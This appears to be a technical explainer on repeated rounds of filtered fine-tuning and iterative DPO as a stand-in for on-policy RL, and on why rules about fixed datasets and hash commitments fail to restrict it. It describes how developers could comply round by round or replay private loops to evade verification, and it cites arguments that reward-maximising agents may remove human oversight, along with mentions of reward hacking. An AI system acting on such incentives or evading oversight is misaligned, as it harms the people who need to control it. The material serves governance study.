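# Repeated rounds of fixed-dataset training as a substitute for on-policy reinforcement learning

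## On-policy reinforcement learning, fixed datasets and the loop between them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system on its own attempts. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the result, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of language models use RL after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It helps models learn to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or work with software tools. The other common method after pretraining is to train on a dataset of good examples that people or other models wrote beforehand.

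On-policy RL needs a steady supply of fresh attempts from the model, while fixed-dataset training uses data collected beforehand. A developer can train a model on a fixed dataset, have it generate a new one, keep the good parts, train on those, and repeat. Each round is ordinary fixed-dataset training, but over many rounds the model learns from its own graded attempts, much as it would in RL. This matters for AI governance because a rule that forbids RL and allows fixed-dataset training may do little to restrict developers.

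### One step of on-policy RL

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a piece of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model viewed this way is called a policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in each situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching at random and, after many episodes, learns to heat the room when it is cold.

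For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the usual setup treats the whole response as one action. A rollout is a prompt with one sampled response, though for a model that works as an agent it can be a long sequence of commands and their results. The reward is a score, which may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, as in RL from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks the answer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

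Suppose the prompt is an algebra problem. The training program samples eight responses from the current weights, and a checker finds two with the right answer. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The program then changes the weights slightly to make the two right responses more probable. It discards all eight and samples eight more from the changed weights. Perhaps three are now right. Some of the errors may be of a kind that the old weights seldom produced, and the checker grades those too. A training run repeats this cycle thousands of times.

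In symbols, write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The simplest form of RL moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The gradient term is the change that would make response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets the weight of that change. The subscript under the expectation means that the responses, or rollouts, come from $\pi_\theta$, the same policy that the training step updates. Training on such rollouts is called on-policy. Most recipes also subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one, which measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from the other. Lambert describes much of the research in this area as a question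 of how to spend a "KL budget".

On-policy training is a matter of degree, and real systems rarely use fresh data for every update. Popular algorithms make several small updates on each batch of rollouts, and in large installations the machines that generate text often use a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained.

### Training on data that already exists

At the other end stands supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given responses. The dataset $D$ exists before the first update, and the direction of change is

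$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The formula contains no reward, though someone may have used one to choose the examples in $D$. The larger difference is that $D$ does not change during training. After a thousand updates, the model makes different mistakes from those it made at the start, but it is still training on the same examples. Developers can also train on fixed preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, but this has the same limitation.

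*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), points out that outside examples, such as those in a fixed dataset, can show a model behaviour that it would not yet reliably produce. Training on the model's own rollouts instead improves its behaviour in the situations it actually reaches, including those caused by its own earlier errors.

The terms are harder to apply when an earlier version of the same model wrote the data. Zhao and colleagues call training off-policy whenever the rollouts do not come from the current policy, including when they are replayed from earlier policies. They separate this from an older RL distinction between offline training, which uses a fixed dataset, and online training, which keeps collecting new experience. Repeated rounds do not fit neatly into either distinction. Training is offline within each round, but the sequence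 as a whole is online. The first update of a round is on-policy because its data comes from the current weights, and the later updates are off-policy. Lambert lists rejection sampling, in which a developer filters a model's responses and fine-tunes on those that remain, as the most basic technique of RLHF. A law against "reinforcement learning" and a law against "on-policy training" could therefore cover different methods, depending on whose definitions the drafters used.

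### Why a rule might single out on-policy RL

Several proposals for governing AI would allow tools but stop autonomous agents. Of these, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, comes closest to a rule about RL. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced system whose objective is to maximise its reward, which people may withhold, has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it gets the opportunity. They are particularly concerned about RL agents that plan far ahead much better than humans do, and they extend the argument to "long-term planning agents" in general. They would ban developers from building sufficiently capable ones and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They do not consider safety tests a substitute, because tests of a sufficiently capable agent are unlikely to reveal its dangerous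 tendencies.

In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen called RL agents with long horizons the central example of the category in current research. He was much more comfortable with imitation learners, because a better imitator of humans only resembles humans more closely. But he acknowledged that someone might retrain a good imitator toward another objective and so release abilities beyond the human level. Repeated rounds of training on filtered data might do something uncomfortably similar.

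In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes restricting AI systems according to their properties. He would "close the gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and very high capability, and would encourage "Tool AI" that stays under human control. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability for harm, while a capable, general but passive system could qualify for lighter regulation. Aguirre concedes that the properties are hard to separate, since a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

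*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best argument for caring about fixed data in particular. It proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. The paper argues that an RL agent changes the real world to increase its reward, whereas training the Scientist AI would change only the system's internal parameters to fit a static dataset, with no feedback loop to the outside. The plan also relies on other safeguards, such as ruling out memory between queries, and the paper warns that asking the system for plans of action could bring back some of the risks. Part of the system would learn from synthetic examples that another part generates, so a blanket ban on model-written training data would also rule out this design.

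A ban on on-policy RL is a proxy for these lines and matches none of them exactly. Its appeal is practical, because there is no agreed way to measure agency, but a training method leaves traces in code, in logs and in the machines that must generate rollouts during training. A regulator who accepted the argument of Cohen and colleagues might therefore allow only training on datasets fixed in advance.

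The proxy is both too broad and too narrow. It would cover ordinary chatbots, which Cohen told the Center for AI Policy are technically reinforcement learners if they have had any RLHF, "just not very strong ones". It would also cover his own design for an RL agent that works in a sealed room and has no stake in anything after the current episode ends. But it would miss an agent that learned its goals by imitation, even though Bengio and colleagues worry that imitating people could pass on human instincts for self-preservation.

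Other proposals avoid the problem by regulating training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit new training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Rounds of fixed-dataset training would presumably count toward these limits like any other training.

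### What a hash of the dataset proves

If a rule permits fixed datasets, a developer needs a way to show that a dataset was fixed. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit digest. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing even one comma gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest; a brute-force search would take around $2^{128}$ attempts.

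In a dataset commitment, the developer publishes the digest before training and can keep the data private. An inspector later receives the file, recomputes the digest and compares the two. A match is nearly conclusive evidence that the file is, byte for byte, the one the developer committed to, which is all the commitment is meant to show.

A file's hash does not show where the data came from. Solutions written by schoolteachers and solutions the developer sampled from its newest checkpoint the night before training both produce a random-looking string. An accurate timestamp does not help either, because both files existed before training.

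The digest also does not show that the developer trained on the file. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) treats that as a separate problem, in which a prover makes a claim about a training run and a verifier checks it. The prover hands over a training transcript containing the run's data, code, settings and checkpoints. A prover who used forbidden data has a strong incentive to report a different dataset, and the paper offers tests to detect the substitution. Aguirre mentions "attested training", in which the training procedure would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used to make a model. Even if this worked perfectly, it would not show who or what had written the data.

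### The loop

The gap between "fixed" and "written by someone else" is what makes the following procedure possible.

1. Freeze the current checkpoint and sample rollouts from it on a set of prompts.
2. Apply a filter, such as a correct final answer or a high score from a reward model, and keep or rank the rollouts accordingly.
3. Hash the resulting dataset and publish the digest.
4. Train on that dataset, and on nothing else, to obtain a new checkpoint.
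5. Return to step 1 with the new checkpoint.

One pass through these steps is a round. Expert iteration, STaR, ReST, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and iterative DPO all follow this pattern, usually without the hash, and differ mainly in the filter and in the kind of training at step 4. The reward is used in the filter, rather than in the training code, to select which rollouts the model will learn from.

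The refresh interval, $s$, is the number of weight updates between one regeneration of the data and the next. A run of 10,000 updates with $s = 1$ regenerates its data at every update and is fully on-policy. With $s = 1{,}000$ the same run has ten rounds, and with $s = 10{,}000$ it has a single fixed dataset. On-policy RL and fixed-dataset training can therefore be seen as different values of $s$, and a legal distinction between them has to set a cutoff at some value of $s$.

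An inspector who saw only one round would have trouble classifying it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with research limits, including reviews of training code and training data. If such reviews covered only step 4, they would find an ordinary fine-tuning script and a file that matches its digest. The evidence of a loop is the link between that file and the previous checkpoint.

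### Two commitment rules that sound alike

"The developer must commit to its training data in advance" can mean two things. Under whole-run commitment, the developer publishes digests of all the data before the run's first update. Under per-round commitment, it publishes a digest of each round's data before that round begins.

Per-round commitment does not restrict the loop. The developer can generate data, filter it, hash it, train on it and repeat, while complying at every stage. With short enough rounds, it could run something very close to on-policy RL and publish a digest every few minutes.

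Whole-run commitment prevents the loop within a single run, because the data for round ten must exist before the run produces its ninth checkpoint and so cannot have come from that checkpoint. A developer can still get around this in two ways. It can finish one run, sample from the final model, commit to the new data and start another run from the same weights, so that each "run" is really one round of the loop. Or it can go through the whole loop in private, save every dataset, publish all the digests and then repeat the training in the open. Whole-run commitment therefore needs a definition of a run that covers the starting weights, and some evidence of what the developer's computers were doing beforehand.

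How much this matters depends on how few rounds are enough to reproduce the effects of on-policy RL. If it takes thousands, the loop is slow and conspicuous, and even a loose limit would constrain it, but if three or four are enough, a developer could fit them into a normal schedule of model releases. It also matters whether an outsider can count, cap or audit the rounds, given that a digest does not show who wrote the data.

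## How expert iteration, STaR, ReST, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and iterative DPO work

Expert iteration is the oldest of these methods. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, where they trained a neural network to play the board game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The network, which they called the apprentice, picked its moves almost instantly. A much slower program, the expert, ran a tree search that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move.

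In each round, the apprentice plays against itself, and the program collects positions from those games. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it favours. A new apprentice trains on those records and then guides the next expert's search. Both get stronger without learning from human games.

The training step is ordinary imitation. If the search tried move $a$ from position $s$ a total of $n(s,a)$ times out of $n(s)$, the loss for that position is

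$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

which is smallest when the apprentice gives each move the same share of probability as the search gave it of its simulations. As with SFT, the formula contains no reward, yet Anthony and colleagues describe expert iteration as "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm".

The basic version ran for three rounds of 243,000 moves each. Each round trained a new network and discarded the old moves. An online version generated only 24,300 new moves per round and trained on the latest 243,000. A second online version kept every move it had generated. Both online versions learned to play considerably better, but they changed both how often new data arrived and how long old data was kept.

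### Keeping the answers that pass a check

For a language model, a simple stand-in for tree search is to sample answers and keep those that a checker accepts. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had thousands of questions with known answers but few worked solutions. They put about ten worked examples in the prompt, and the model wrote its reasoning, called a rationale, and a final answer for each question. They kept the rationales that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and used the resulting model to write the next set. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

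On its own, this loop stalls because questions that the model always gets wrong never enter the training set. STaR therefore has the model retry those questions with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new rationale reaches that answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint, so the recorded prompt is not the one that produced the response. Given the recorded prompt, the checkpoint that wrote the response might assign it a low probability.

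Zelikman and colleagues ran 16 rounds on adding whole numbers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they ran 36 rounds and then 10 more with hints. The refresh interval $s$, the number of training steps per round, started at 40 and grew by 20% each round until they capped it at 7,912 in round 30. A regulator setting a minimum $s$ would have to decide which part of such a run to measure.

Checking only the final answer doesn't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. One of STaR's test sets is multiple choice with five options, so guessing gives the right answer about a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues generated one answer per question with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. When they sampled more randomly, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. Later methods still sample randomly,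 usually from stronger models, and use large numbers of samples instead of hints.

### The loss on filtered samples

All the methods in this family that keep only good answers use essentially the same training step. Write $D_k$ for the dataset of round $k$, which contains the prompts and the responses that passed the filter. The SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

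As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $x$ is a prompt. $|D_k|$ is the number of examples, and $y$ is a kept response of $T$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Lowering the loss makes the kept responses more probable, token by token.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write the step in a form that shows where the reward went. Up to a constant factor, training maximises

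$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_k(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frozen checkpoint that wrote the responses and $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying a response's term by 0 has the same effect as deleting the response from the file. Singh and colleagues identify the sampling policy as the key difference from standard RL, which draws $y$ from the model in training.

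ReST-EM is a simplified form of ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on machine translation. ReST alternates between two steps. In the Grow step, the current model generates a large set of outputs and a reward model scores them. In the Improve step, the developer fine-tunes the model on the outputs that score above a threshold. ReST performs several Improve steps on the same Grow dataset and raises the threshold each time, so later steps train on fewer, higher-scoring outputs. Gulcehre and colleagues also added human-written outputs to the data and started each Improve step from the latest model.

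Reusing each dataset saves computation, since generating text takes a lot of it. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) also says that the fixed dataset lowers the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. That seems plausible within one Grow step, because training on fixed data can't expose new flaws in the reward model. The argument is weaker over many Grow steps, because each new dataset can include outputs that exploit such flaws.

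ReST-EM drops the rising threshold, which makes no difference when every score is 0 or 1. Singh and colleagues used it to train Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and APPS, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. In each round, the latest checkpoint generated 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming task, and the filter kept at most 10 correct ones for each. This limit kept easy problems, which the model solves most often, from filling the dataset. They ran three rounds on MATH. They considered using STaR's hints, but in early tests the hints produced many more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning.

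### Correct answers, distinct answers and best answers

The choice of filter affects what the model learns and what an inspector sees in the dataset. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues named rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). They first fine-tuned a LLaMA model on the human solutions in GSM8K, then had it write up to 100 solutions per question. A program removed solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, then kept one for each distinct list of equations, so solutions with the same calculations in different words counted once.

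Most of the correct solutions were repeats. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced about 53 correct solutions per question, of which about 5 were distinct. The 33-billion-parameter model produced about 89, of which fewer than 3 were distinct, and RFT did not improve it. Yuan and colleagues trained the original pretrained model on the new and human solutions combined, and stopped after one round.

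RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) selects responses by ranking them instead of checking whether they are correct. In each round, it samples $K$ responses to each of 2,048 prompts, scores them with a reward model and fine-tunes the current model on the best response to each prompt. The next round uses a new batch of prompts. Ranking always keeps one response per prompt, even when all $K$ are poor. The reward levelled off after about 10 to 12 rounds with $K$ at 16 or 32, and after 15 to 18 rounds with $K$ at 8. A 12-round run therefore trains on fewer than 25,000 responses, which is a small dataset for fine-tuning.

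Dong and colleagues argue that people can read the selected responses and so notice reward hacking. This is an advantage of working in rounds, because a RAFT dataset is complete before the model trains on it. On-policy RL also produces text that people could read, but the model has usually been updated by the time anyone does.

A regulator cannot reliably infer the training procedure from the names of these methods. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses "rejection fine-tuning" for a procedure in which a teacher model, such as GPT-4, writes the solutions. The student therefore trains on another model's data, and repeating the procedure does not create a feedback loop unless the student's own responses are used at some stage. *ReST-RL* (2025) keeps part of the older name but adds online RL. It filters earlier outputs to choose promising starting points, then trains on newly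 sampled continuations.

### Learning from the rejected answers as well

A filter that keeps only good answers throws away what the bad ones could teach. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for preference data. Call the preferred response to a prompt $x$ the winner, $y_w$, and the rejected one the loser, $y_l$. For either response, let

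$$h_\theta(x,y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy whose weights do not change during the round. A positive $h_\theta$ means that the model in training gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_k}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

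The expectation is an average over the prompts and pairs in the dataset $D_k$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model near the reference, because with a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in the probabilities is enough to make the loss small.

When training starts from the reference model, $h_\theta$ is 0 for both responses and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx 0.693$. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, then with $\beta=0.1$ the number inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1\times(\log 2-\log 0.5)\approx 0.139$ and the loss falls to about 0.626. The drop is small because $\beta$ is small, so moving the model further from the reference can still reduce the loss.

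Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $h_\theta$, so it can fall even when the winner becomes less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

Original DPO trains on one fixed dataset and does no sampling during training. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, turned it into a loop called Iterative DPO. The first iteration trained on 10,000 human preferences. The resulting model then wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new instructions, a fixed reward model scored them, and the best and worst of each four formed a new pair for the second and final iteration. They detail the procedure for their own loss, Pairwise Cringe, and apply it to DPO "in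 a similar manner". In that procedure, both iterations start from the same SFT model, and the second trains on both the human pairs and the new ones.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate reward model. Their model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt and graded them on a five-point scale. They averaged three gradings of each answer, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and discarded pairs with equal scores. This gave 3,964 pairs for the first round of DPO and 6,942 for the second. A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts. Because the same network writes and grades the answers, the filter changes whenever the weights do, so rerunning an earlier filter requires the checkpoint that was used at the time.

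### Starting weights and the reference model

Each round produces a new dataset, which the developer can use to train either the latest checkpoint or the original model. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues did so to limit drift from it. Singh and colleagues also compared the two options on programming tasks with one of their smaller models. Restarting and continuing gave similar results on APPS, the source of the training problems, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a different programming test. This is a reason to try restarting, but one comparison on one model doesn't show that restarting is generally better.

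When each round restarts from the base model, what the model learned in earlier rounds still carries over, because the next run trains on the responses it wrote. But restarting hides this history from an inspector. The final model is produced from the base model by a single fine-tuning run on a single file, so its training transcript could be complete and accurate without mentioning the intermediate checkpoints. A rule that defined a run as an unbroken chain of weights would count only one round, however many the developer used to produce that file.

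In DPO, developers choose the reference model separately from the weights that training starts from. They can keep the original SFT model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ throughout or reset it to the latest checkpoint each round. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference when it generated the preference pairs, so that the reference matches the data. In later rounds the latest checkpoint generates the pairs, so the same reasoning favours a reset.

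Resetting the reference model each round constrains training less than keeping it fixed, because each round holds the model near where the previous round ended rather than near the original starting point. Many small movements can then add up to a large one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, reset both the starting weights and the reference in each of three rounds and regenerated the data each time. Their loss is related to DPO but also accounts for how much better the preferred response scored. If a regulator limited each round's KL divergence from its reference model, a developer who reset the reference would get the full allowance again every round.

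Methods that use the SFT loss can discourage drift from the initial model when they filter responses, although the loss itself has no reference model. Dong and colleagues tested a version of RAFT that subtracts a penalty from a response's score when the current model gives the response a higher probability than the initial model did. This kept the model closer to its starting point, with some loss of reward.

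### The methods side by side

| Method | Who writes the responses | Filter | Loss | Each round starts from | Older data | Rounds in the original work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, basic version (Anthony and colleagues) | Apprentice reaches the positions; tree search picks the moves | None; the search supplies better moves | Imitation of the search | Fresh weights | Discarded | 3 |
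| STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) | Latest checkpoint, one answer per question, plus retries with a hint | Correct final answer | SFT | Original model | Discarded | 16 on addition; 36 on GSM8K, then 10 with hints |
| ReST, as Singh and colleagues describe it | Latest checkpoint | Reward above a rising threshold | SFT | Latest checkpoint | Human examples added | Repeated Grow steps, with several Improve steps for each |
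| ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues) | Latest checkpoint, 32 or 64 per problem | Correct answer or passed tests, at most 10 per problem | SFT | Base model | Discarded | 3 on MATH |
| RFT (Yuan and colleagues) | Model fine-tuned on human solutions, up to 100 per question | Correct answer and arithmetic, no repeats | SFT | Pretrained model | Human solutions kept | 1 |
| RAFT (Dong and colleagues) | Latest checkpoint, 8 to 32 per prompt | Highest reward-model score | SFT | Latest checkpoint | Discarded | About 10 to 18 |
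| Iterative DPO (Xu and colleagues) | Latest checkpoint, 4 per prompt | Best and worst by a fixed reward model | DPO | SFT model | Human pairs kept | 2, the first on human pairs |
| Self-Rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | Latest checkpoint, 4 per prompt | Best and worst by its own grading | DPO | Latest checkpoint | Discarded | 3, the first being SFT on seed data |
| Iterative RPO (Sun and colleagues) | Latest checkpoint | Highest-scoring response against a random one | Relative of DPO | Latest checkpoint | Discarded | 3 |

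The numbers in the last column do not all measure the same thing. The model trains on its own answers in only one of Iterative DPO's two iterations and in two of Self-Rewarding's three. In ReST, one Grow step can supply data for several training runs, so counting training runs would give more rounds than counting datasets. A legal cap would work better if it counted the times a trained checkpoint generates data for a later model.

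### One prompt through two rounds

Suppose a developer is training a model on the prompt "Three pens cost \$2. How much do 12 pens cost?", whose answer is \$8. The developer samples eight answers from checkpoint A, keeps those that end in 8 and removes repeated calculations. Training on the remaining answers gives checkpoint B, which then answers the same prompt eight more times.

| Sample | Round 1, written by checkpoint A | Kept? | Round 2, written by checkpoint B | Kept? |
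|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 2 = 24 | No | 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8 | Yes |
| 2 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8 | Yes | 12 × 2 = 24 | No |
| 3 | 12 × 2 = 24 | No | 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 12 − 4 = 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 12 ÷ 2 = 6, 6 × 3 = 18 | No | 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 + 2 = 6 | No |
| 5 | 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67, 0.67 × 12 = 8.04 | No | 6 pens cost 4, so 12 cost 8 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 12 − 4 = 8 | Yes | 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8 | No, repeat |
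| 7 | 12 × 2 = 24 | No | 12 × 2 = 24 | No |
| 8 | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | No | 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8 | No, repeat |

In round 1 the filter keeps samples 2 and 6, so the first dataset contains two lines for this prompt. The reasoning in sample 2 is sound. Sample 6 reaches 8 by luck, since subtracting 4 from 12 makes no sense here. The filter accepts it anyway because it checks only the final answer. It also rejects sample 5, which used the right method but rounded too early.

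Checkpoint B gets five answers right. It has learned to start by dividing 12 by 3, but it has also learned the lucky mistake, which appears again in sample 3. Sample 5 uses a correct method that did not appear in round 1. Sample 4 contains a new error, a half-learned version of the right method, which checkpoint A would probably not have produced often if sampled again. The second dataset has three lines for this prompt.

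In SFT, the developer leaves sample 4 out of the training file, so the model learns nothing directly from it. For DPO, the developer could instead pair sample 5 as the winner with sample 4 as the loser, and training would make the new error less likely. A second round of DPO can correct mistakes that the first round introduced in this way.

In each round, the developer hashes the file that the training program will read. For SFT, this file contains the kept prompts and responses from the whole batch, in their final format. The developer hashes the first file after filtering checkpoint A's answers and publishes the digest before the first weight update of round 1. In round 2, the developer hashes the new file after filtering checkpoint B's answers and again publishes the digest before the first update. If the developer keeps old data, the second file also contains the lines of the first.

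For DPO, the file contains each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. The loss also depends on the reference model, so the file alone does not determine the training, and a useful commitment would include a digest of the reference model's weights. If those weights match a recent checkpoint, the inspector has some evidence that the developer is training in repeated rounds.

Neither kind of training file records how the filter worked. The eleven rejected answers in the table are not in the SFT files, and the developer could delete them after filtering. To let someone check the selection later, the developer would also have to hash the filter's code, the weights of checkpoints A and B, and the raw file of all sixteen answers and their scores. The training programs don't need the raw file, so a developer would keep it only if a rule required it.

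## Theory of what one round does and how rounds add up

The first weight update in a round of filtered fine-tuning is the same as an RL update except for its size. Later updates in the round resemble RL updates less and less, until the developer generates new data. Over several rounds, the changes to the model's probabilities multiply, so under ideal conditions a few rounds can match on-policy RL with a weak KL penalty.

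### The first update of a round

REINFORCE is the basic RL update from the first section. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward on a prompt $x$ is $p_\theta$, the probability that the model answers correctly. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, REINFORCE moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta = \sum_{y\text{ correct}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

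This sum equals the average, over the model's own responses, of the reward times the gradient term, because wrong responses contribute 0.

Now suppose the developer samples from a frozen checkpoint $\pi_k$, whose success rate is $p_k$, and runs SFT on the correct responses. The direction is an average over those responses only:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\; r=1\big] = \frac{1}{p_k}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

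When the round starts, the model in training is still $\pi_k$, so the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in length. If two of eight responses are correct, the SFT step is four times as long, and dividing its learning rate by four makes the updates identical.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove this for a whole batch of prompts, where the factor is the share of all responses that are correct. They study an unintended loop in which users publish a model's good outputs and the next model trains on them. The proof assumes a 0/1 reward, data from the current checkpoint, and a file that contains every correct response. They also show that if the file keeps correct responses from older checkpoints, SFT on it is still a form of REINFORCE, but each old response counts more or less depending on how likely the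 current model is to write it.

### Later updates in the same round

After the first update, $\pi_\theta$ is no longer $\pi_k$. A developer who wanted the true RL direction from the old samples would have to correct for this with a ratio, called an importance weight:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\Big[\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\;r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Big].$$

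SFT omits the importance ratio, so a correct response that has become twice as likely since the round began still gets a weight of one when it should get two.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what SFT does instead. They apply the inequality $z \ge 1+\log z$ to the ratio and obtain

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\,r\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big] + \text{constant}.$$

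The right-hand side is the SFT objective on filtered data, up to a constant factor, so SFT raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The two sides are equal at the start of the round, so when the bound rises, the expected reward rises by at least as much, provided that there are enough samples to estimate the bound. This holds only if rewards are non-negative and the old checkpoint gives some probability to everything the new model can write.

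The bound is close while the model stays near $\pi_k$. If a response has become 10% more likely, $z$ is 1.1 and $1+\log z$ is about 1.095. At $z=2$ the bound gives 1.69, and at $z=10$ only 3.3. Qin and Springenberg point out that the bound loosens over the course of training.

They illustrate the problem with two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left one does so half of the time. If the starting policy pulls each equally often, two thirds of the rewarded pulls are on the right lever, so SFT on the rewarded pulls produces a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time. More training on the same data can't improve on that, whereas RL would continue until the policy always pulled right. But if the developer collects new pulls from the latest policy and filters again, the odds of pulling right double each round, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. After five rounds they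 are 32:1, and the policy pulls right 97% of the time.

Qin and Springenberg also propose a way to get more from a fixed dataset. They give each example an approximate importance weight, computed from a slightly older copy of the model in training, and clip extreme weights to limit noise. On the same curated data, this did better than plain SFT on a mathematics competition test. However, reweighting can't supply responses that are missing from the dataset.

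### How the file weights easy and hard prompts

The identity with REINFORCE holds when every correct response gets its own line in the file, so that a prompt with 20 correct responses has 20 times the influence of a prompt with one. Many developers limit the number of lines per prompt, which changes the objective.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the effect for right-or-wrong rewards. REINFORCE maximises the average of $p$, the success rate on a prompt. If each prompt has the same total weight however many correct responses it has, the direction for that prompt is

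$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{p} = \nabla_\theta\log p .$$

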